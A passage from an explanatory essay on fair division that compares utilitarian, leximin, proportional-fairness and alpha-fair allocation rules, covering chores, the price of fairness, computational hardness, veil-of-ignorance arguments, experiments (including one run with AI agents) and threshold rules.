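Vic must get the piano or have nothing. Sam and Tess then share the eleven goods with the same values as before, so leximin gives them ten and one. The normalised totals are equal only because Sam put 99 points on the piano, which goes to Vic. Eckart and colleagues prove that with three or more people, the rule for any α above 1 can fail even proportionality up to one good, and that the rule for any α below 1 can fail it with just two people. Celine and colleagues extend this beyond the alpha family, showing that with normalised values and at least three people, maximising the product of values is the only rule based on a sum of separate terms that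 guarantees EF1.

### Chores

When people share chores, each person has a cost for each chore and wants a low total. An allocation is EF1 if, whenever one person envies another, removing one chore from the envious person's own bundle would end that envy.

Nobody has found a rule for chores that works as choosing the largest product does for goods. The argument with many identical goods helps explain why. If a planner scores allocations by people's costs and always splits identical chores almost equally, then by the same argument the score can depend only on the product of the costs. Lower costs are better, so the planner must choose the smallest product, but the equal split has the largest. With two people and costs of (1, 1), for example, moving half a unit of cost from one to the other gives (1.5, 0.5) and cuts the product from 1 to 0.75.

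Eckart and colleagues prove the stronger result that no rule based only on people's costs can guarantee a better bound than *n* times each person's fair share, even if we leave out any fixed number of chores. This is the worst possible bound, because a person given every chore bears *n* times their fair share.

Normalising helps when there are two people. Suppose Sam and Tess share eleven chores, each costing Sam 1 and Tess 10. A planner who minimises the sum of squared costs gives Sam all eleven, for a sum of 121. After normalising, the planner gives one of them five chores and the other six. Eckart and colleagues show that for two people, minimising the sum of normalised costs, each raised to the same power, gives an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation for any power of 2 or more, and that lower powers can fail. With *n* people, powers below *n* can fail, and they leave open whether powers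 of *n* or more always work.

For years it was also unclear whether an EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation of chores always exists. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proved that it does when costs are additive. The proof combines a fixed-point argument with a step-by-step algorithm, rather than maximising a welfare function. The fixed-point argument shows that a suitable allocation must exist without constructing it.

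### The cost in total value

Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, measure how much total value each rule can lose when each person values all the goods together at 1. For two people, the worst-case loss under the rule that maximises the product of people's values is between 14.8 and 20 per cent of the largest possible total. Under maximin and leximin it is exactly a third. When the goods can be split, the corresponding losses are 6.7 per cent for proportional fairness and 11.1 per cent for leximin.

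One of their examples shows how leximin loses so much total utility. Three goods are worth 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 to Sam, and 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49 to Tess. Total utility is largest, at 1.48, when Sam gets the first two goods and Tess the third, for utilities of 0.99 and 0.49. A leximin planner instead gives one person the first good and the other person the rest, so that both have 0.5. This raises the lowest utility by 0.01 but lowers the total by 0.48. A planner who maximises the product of utilities chooses the allocation with the largest total.

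With *n* people, maximizing the product of utilities and leximin both always achieve a total utility of at least 1. If the total were less, each person would value someone else's bundle more than its owner does. Linking each person to the owner of such a bundle must eventually form a circle. Giving each person in the circle the bundle of the person they are linked to would improve both the product and the sorted list of utilities. No total can exceed *n*, so neither rule loses more than 1 − 1/*n* of the best possible total.

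Both rules can lose almost that much. Suppose the first person wants only the first good. Everyone else values their favourite good at 0.99 and their second choice at 0.01. The second person's favourite is also the first good, and each later person's favourite is the second choice of the person before them. Everyone can get something only if all but the first person settle for their second choice. With ten people, the total is then 1.09 instead of 8.91, a loss of 88 per cent. If the goods could be split, the loss with ten people would be at most 47 per cent under proportional fairness and 67 per cent under leximin.

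Requiring only EF1 loses less of the total. For two people, some EF1 allocation always comes within 13.4 per cent of the largest total. For *n* people, a later algorithm by Barman, Bhaskar and Shah always finds an EF1 allocation that keeps a share of the largest total on the order of 1/√*n*, compared with 1/*n* in the worst case for the largest product. Much of the worst-case loss therefore comes from insisting on the largest product, and a planner who mainly wants to limit envy could avoid it.

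Plain maximin can do far worse. Suppose two of three people want only the same indivisible good. One of them must go without it, so the lowest utility is zero under every allocation and all allocations tie, including those in which nobody gets anything they want.

### Finding the allocation

The utilitarian rule is easy to apply because it gives each good to whoever values it most. The other rules are hard to apply even when two people value every good identically. Maximising the lowest utility or the product then means making the two bundles as equal in value as possible, which is essentially the problem that makes fair electricity schedules hard to find. Leximin is at least as hard as maximin, since every leximin allocation also maximises the lowest utility.

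In practice, the values people enter are often easy enough to compute with. When each person divides 1,000 points among the goods in whole numbers, Caragiannis and colleagues solve cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds.

For larger problems, a planner may have to accept an approximation. Researchers measure this by the geometric mean of utilities, which is the *n*th root of the product. Barman and his co-authors' method guarantees about 69 per cent of the maximum, and its allocation is also EF1 and Pareto optimal. Its running time depends on the size of the values, so it is fast when these are small. Nobody improved on the 69 per cent for over eight years, until Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare*, proved a slightly better guarantee. According to Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, the improvement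 is only about 10⁻⁸⁰, so it has no practical benefit but proves that the old figure wasn't a limit.

Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn proved that guaranteeing more than about 93.5 per cent is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowers this threshold to 92.9 per cent, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved claim that a certain labelling problem is hard.

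In Viswanathan's hard cases, there are enough large goods for two-thirds of the people, and only four people want each small good. If the large goods are assigned more or less at random, all four people who want a given small good already have a large one (⅔)⁴ = 16/81 of the time, and that share of the small goods' value is mostly wasted. A clever assignment avoids this waste, but it is hard to tell whether one exists. Without one, the people who have no large good get on average at most 65/81 of what they could have had. Since they are a third of the population, the geometric mean falls to the cube root of 65/81, or 92.9 per cent, of what it could have been.

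Simplifying people's values makes these allocations only a little easier to compute. Aggarwal and colleagues study *lexicographic* values, where each good is worth more to a person than all the goods they rank below it put together. They can guarantee about 71 per cent of the largest possible geometric mean of utilities, and can find the exact maximum quickly if everyone ranks the goods in the same order and the number of people is fixed. When the number of people is not fixed, maximising the product of utilities is still NP-hard, and so is maximising the lowest utility.

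A close approximation can also lose the fairness that justified the rule. If Sam gets four of the eleven identical goods and Tess seven, the product is 280 instead of 300 and the geometric mean is 97 per cent of its maximum. But Sam would still envy Tess if we removed one of her goods, so the allocation isn't EF1.

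## How can a planner choose between the rules?

A planner can use the principles behind each rule to see what adopting it involves, but still has to decide which principles to accept. The best-known argument for giving priority to the worst-off is that people would choose principles that do so if they didn't know who they would be.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing how to divide income without knowing whose share they would get. Rawls called this the *veil of ignorance*. Nobody behind the veil can favour themselves, so whatever they choose has some claim to be fair. As *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out, Harsanyi and Rawls drew very different conclusions from this thought experiment.

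Harsanyi thought a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone. That person's expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities, so they would choose the option with the highest average. The earlier options (1, 10, 10), (3, 8, 8) and (4, 5, 5) have averages of 7, 6.3 and 4.7, so this person would choose (1, 10, 10). If the number of people is fixed, this is the utilitarian rule.

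Rawls thought the same person would choose (4, 5, 5), because it has the best worst position. Teng, Wang and Yang give three reasons in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*. People behind the veil may not know how likely each position is. Some positions might be almost unacceptable to them. A further gain isn't worth the risk of losing primary goods, such as basic rights and opportunities.

According to *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, Harsanyi replied that it is "extremely irrational" to let very unlikely bad outcomes decide everything. Suppose that everyone in one society has 1.01, while in a second society one person in a million has 1 and the rest have 100. Someone who follows maximin behind the veil of ignorance chooses the first society, giving up a near-certain 100 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of getting 1 instead of 1.01.

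Much of the dispute is about whether people behind the veil can use probabilities. Harsanyi relied on a theory of rational choice by the statistician Leonard Savage, who believed it worked only in "small worlds", where people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. People choosing the basic institutions of a society don't know all of this. But not knowing the probabilities is a poor reason to ignore every outcome except the worst.

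Harsanyi's argument also doesn't always favour the largest total income, because people may dislike risk. If the numbers in the three options are incomes and utility grows with the logarithm of income, the option with the largest product, (3, 8, 8), has the highest average utility. If utility has the form used in alpha-fairness, α measures how much a person dislikes risk, and leximin is the limit as α grows without bound. Teng and his co-authors argue that Rawls's reasoning doesn't need such extreme caution, because the risk of losing something essential is enough to make an ordinary person careful.

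The philosopher R. M. Hare objected in 1973 that this argument supports insurance rather than maximin. People insure their houses because losing one without being able to buy another would be a disaster, but they don't spend all they have on making the worst case as good as possible. If even the worst-off have enough, someone who only wants insurance would accept a small loss at the bottom for a very large gain elsewhere.

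Chen and Hooker summarise Rawls's argument without relying on gambling. A rational person will accept being the worst-off only if they would have been even worse off under any other policy. The person who has 4 in (4, 5, 5) can accept that allocation, because they would have had 3 or 1 under the others. But the other two have 5 each and could have had 10. The argument works only if the worst-off person's complaint overrides theirs, which is what it was supposed to show.

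### Tiny gains and large losses

The main objection to leximin is that a tiny gain for one person outweighs any loss to any number of better-off people, as long as they stay better off than that person was before the gain. The economist Bertil Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne have defended leximin by starting from equality instead of the veil of ignorance.

Suppose a planner always accepts a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, and otherwise prefers the more equal option. Switching between (1, 100) and (2, 3) harms someone in either direction, so the planner chooses (2, 3), which is more equal. A planner who always reasons like this satisfies Hammond equity, which leads to leximin when combined with strong Pareto and anonymity. On this view, an egalitarian who refuses to make some people worse off just to bring them level with others arrives at leximin.

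A critic can accept that equality matters and still reject this argument, because it puts equality first whenever equality conflicts with other benefits. In the example, one person loses 97 so that the other can gain 1. Someone who weighs equality against other benefits could reasonably think that loss is too large.

Defenders of leximin can reply that the alternatives permit the opposite extreme, in which enough small gains to well-off people outweigh a severe loss to a poor one. Suppose a planner uses alpha-fairness with α = 2. The worst-off person falls from 2 to 1, while many people who have 100 rise to 101. The worst-off person's loss lowers the total score by ½, and each other person's gain raises it by 1/10,100, so the planner accepts the change if more than 5,050 people gain. Any rule that adds up a separate term for each person has this problem.

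With α = 10, the planner would accept the same change only if about 12 billion billion people gained, which is far more than any real population. A planner can therefore rule out this particular trade without adopting leximin, although α = 10 already gives the worst-off very strong priority.

### Arguments about proportional fairness

The main advantage of proportional fairness is that the planner doesn't need a common unit of utility. It is also a compromise between maximising the total and maximising the minimum. Of the three options above, it selects (3, 8, 8), which has neither the largest total nor the highest minimum.

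Another argument comes from bargaining. Harsanyi and others showed that certain rational ways of bargaining lead to the deal with the largest product, as Chen and Hooker note. Suppose Ash demands three of the four clinic days, Birch demands two, and neither town gets the clinic if they can't agree. Ash would get 90 patients under its own demand and 60 under Birch's, so it should hold out only if the risk of failure is below one-third. Birch would get 20 under its own demand and 10 under Ash's, so it should hold out if the risk is below one-half. Ash is less willing to risk failure, so it gives way. If the less willing town always makes the next concession, the two end up at the deal with the largest product.

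Chen and Hooker object that rational bargaining can lead to an unfair deal if the starting point is unfair, as when the health ministry's fallback plan favoured Ash. The planner could instead start from no service for either town, regardless of what would happen if talks failed. But the product would then no longer describe the deal the towns would reach, so it would need another justification.

The choice of zero is a problem even without bargaining. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) point out that the alpha-fair formula needs positive utilities, which a planner can ensure by adding a constant to everyone's utility. But the size of the constant can change the decision, so proportional fairness is hard to defend unless zero means something definite, such as no treatment or no income.

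### What people choose in experiments

In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested the veil of ignorance on 98 groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students ranked four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. In most versions of the experiment, they then made practice choices among income distributions, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income.

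The averages below assume that 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent of people are in the five income classes, from highest to lowest.

| Sample distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $20,750 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $19,150 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $19,850 | $17,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,050 | $6,000 |

In most versions, each group then had to agree unanimously on a principle for a final, higher-stakes payment. The students didn't know which distributions the experimenters would use or which income class they would be in. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters chose a distribution at random.

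Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average alone, and only one chose the highest minimum. Another seven groups, all in Poland, failed to agree. The experimenters there ended the session at the first deadlock.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the results support neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. But the North American groups set low minimums, about $10,300 to $11,300 on average. Every distribution in the table meets such a minimum, so a group with that rule would pick distribution 1, as it would if it only maximised the average. This looks more like Hare's insurance than maximin. The Polish groups set a much higher minimum, about $19,700 on average.

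Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results show which of four principles students preferred when small sums were at stake, and proportional fairness wasn't one of the four. A popular rule also isn't necessarily fair, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that choices people make without knowing their own interests have some moral weight.

Teng and colleagues tested whether people become more cautious when a bad outcome also deprives them of something they need later. Each person chose how to divide money between two players without knowing which player they would be. The options ran from (240, 0) to (0, 120), and each step took 20 from the first player and gave 10 to the second. The maximin choice was (80, 80), and 10 of 70 people (14 per cent) made it. In another version, anyone who got less than 75 also lost a numerical scale that made a later paid task much easier, and 33 of 61 people (54 per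 cent) chose (80, 80).

This supports Rawls's point about essential goods, but it is weak evidence against Harsanyi. Choosing (80, 80) instead of (240, 0) gave each person 40 less on average. Without the scale, people completed about seven fewer tasks, worth 30 each, so a 50 per cent chance of losing it meant an average loss of about 110. Someone who only wanted the highest average would usually have chosen (80, 80) too.

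*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting group and chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged members or maximise the group's total harvest. In four of the studies, people were more likely to choose helping the disadvantaged if they didn't know their own position. The effect was not statistically significant in the other study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

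The studies also tested whether people would stand by their choice after learning their position. In the second study, some people chose to help the disadvantaged but then moved to a position where they would gain from switching. Of these, 66 per cent kept their choice if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30 per cent if they hadn't. But people had only two principles to choose from, so the studies can't show whether they would have preferred a compromise such as a guaranteed minimum.

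It is also unclear whether people behind a veil are thinking about fairness or about risk. In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, people's mention of fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice far better than their attitude to risk did. But people may have chosen for other reasons and cited fairness afterwards. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and others in which how people divided money among three strangers closely matched the gambles they chose for themselves. Even those who didn't choose maximin tended to pay attention to the lowest payoff.

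*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. The highest average with a guaranteed minimum won in 29 of 33 groups, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. But the results depended on the model and the language. Groups using Chinese models chose the highest minimum 14 times out of 33, compared with 4 out of 33 for groups using American models. When the agents worked in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree. The experiment is therefore evidence about the models and their instructions, and adds little to the evidence on what people would choose.

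### Picking a value of alpha

A planner who wants something between the utilitarian rule and leximin could ask how many units they would take from someone with twice as much to give one unit to the worse-off person. If the answer is three, α is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. The planner should then check what this α implies for larger gaps. They would have to accept taking up to 9 units from someone with four times as much, and up to about 38 from someone with ten times as much. If those numbers seem wrong, no single value of α fits the planner's views.

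The planner may not need an exact answer. In the choice between (1, 10, 10), (3, 8, 8) and (4, 5, 5), any answer between about 1.4 and 8 units leads to (3, 8, 8).

Chen and Hooker think it is hard to know which α suits a given problem, because α has no meaning outside the formula. A planner can instead calculate the results for several values and choose one with an acceptable gap between groups and an acceptable loss in the total, as the figures for Sitka allow. This is easier to explain to the public, but the same value may produce very different gaps and losses in another problem.

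### Setting a limit on the cost of fairness

In 2012, Hooker and H. P. Williams proposed a rule in which a planner follows maximin until the cost becomes too high. The planner sets a threshold Δ, measured in units of utility. For two people, the score is

*u*₁ + *u*₂ if the gap between them is at least Δ, and 2 × min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Δ otherwise.

In the clinic example, if the staff can mix schedules, (120, 0) scores 120 and (30, 30) scores 60 + Δ. Equality means 60 fewer patients in total, so the planner chooses it if Δ is more than 60. If Δ is less than 60, the planner chooses (120, 0) and Birch gets nothing. No value of Δ leads the planner to choose two days in each town.

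With more people, the planner counts the worst-off person, and anyone more than Δ above them, at their actual utility. Everyone else counts as having the worst-off person's utility plus Δ, so that the score doesn't jump when someone's utility crosses the Δ threshold.

Chen and Hooker also describe the reverse rule, in which the planner follows the utilitarian rule until inequality becomes too great. The planner ignores any part of a person's utility that is more than Δ above the lowest person's utility. The table shows which option a planner would choose under each rule.

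| Rule | Chooses (1, 10, 10) | Chooses (3, 8, 8) | Chooses (4, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-fairness | α below 0.44 | α from 0.44 to just over 3 | α above that |
| Maximin until it costs too much | Δ below 4.5 | Never | Δ above 4.5 |
| Utilitarian until too unequal | Δ above 8 | Δ from 2.5 to 8 | Δ below 2.5 |

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, identify a serious weakness in the Hooker–Williams rule. If Δ is 10, (4, 4, 4) and (4, 14, 14) have the same score, because everyone is within 10 of the lowest. This matters when one person can gain very little whatever the planner does, because once the planner has helped that person as much as possible, the rule gives almost no guidance on fairness among the others.

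One solution is to use leximin instead of maximin. The planner first maximises a threshold score to find the lowest utility and fixes it, then repeats the process with a new score for the second-lowest utility, and so on. Each score weighs priority for that person against total utility, and the parameter Δ sets the balance. A Δ of zero gives the utilitarian rule, and an unlimited Δ gives leximin. In tests on health-care spending and the location of emergency shelters, the calculation took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

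Neither the original rule nor the leximin version always satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. With Δ = 5, for instance, the original rule gives (0, 2, 8) a score of 13 and (0, 3, 7) a score of 12. Moving a unit from the richest person to the middle one lowers the score because the planner counts the richest person's loss but not the middle person's gain. Both versions satisfy a weaker condition, which covers only transfers that take equal amounts from everyone at the top and give equal amounts to everyone at the bottom.

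### Doing well by every standard

A planner who can't decide between the rules could look for an allocation that is close to the best possible under each of them. Goel and colleagues do this by choosing the allocation that maximizes a measure based on the sums of the *k* lowest utilities.

In one example, two people share one unit of food. The first person's utility is the square root of their share, and the second person's is half the square root of theirs.

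| Allocation | Food | Utilities | Share of highest minimum | Share of largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.89, 0.22) | 50% | 100% |
| Proportional fairness | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.35) | 79% | 95% |
| Leximin | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.45, 0.45) | 100% | 80% |
| Goel and colleagues | (0.36, 0.64) | (0.60, 0.40) | 89% | 89% |

Their allocation achieves at least 89 per cent of the maximum on every welfare function that their measure covers. This doesn't make it the fairest option, because a planner who is sure that the total matters most, or that the worst-off do, has no reason to accept a loss of up to 11 per cent.

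The guarantee is weaker in larger and more unequal problems. For convex feasible sets, Goel and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the ratio of the average utility under the utilitarian rule to the highest possible minimum utility. If this ratio is 16, some allocation reaches at least a tenth of the maximum by every standard. The proof averages a small number of allocations, each best for some *k*.

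Bertsimas and colleagues consider the average of the utilitarian, proportionally fair and leximin allocations, which is simpler to find but can be wasteful. In the food example, using each allocation a third of the time gives average utilities of about (0.68, 0.34). Always using the proportionally fair allocation would give each person 3.5 per cent more utility. The planner can avoid this waste by averaging the shares of food instead of the utilities, which gives each person half the food.

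### Equal selection rates

Planners sometimes simplify the problem by requiring equal *selection rates*, so that, for example, the same share of each group gets a loan or a job interview. Chen, Hooker and Leben compare this requirement with alpha-fairness. They assume that members of a disadvantaged group start with lower utility and that some of them may gain less from selection.

In one case, the planner selects 60 per cent of all applicants. Selection adds between 0.2 and 1 to the utility of each person in the disadvantaged group, and between 0.5 and 1.5 to that of everyone else. An alpha-fair planner selects the same share of each group when α is about 0.83. A proportionally fair planner selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group, because the same gain is a larger percentage increase for someone who starts with less.

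They find that equal selection rates usually correspond to an α below 1, so a proportionally fair planner would often favour the disadvantaged group more than equal rates do. The exception is when selection would harm many of that group's members, such as borrowers who would probably lose their homes. An alpha-fair planner never selects someone whom selection would harm if there are enough others to choose from. Equal rates may then require a very large α or be impossible under any α.
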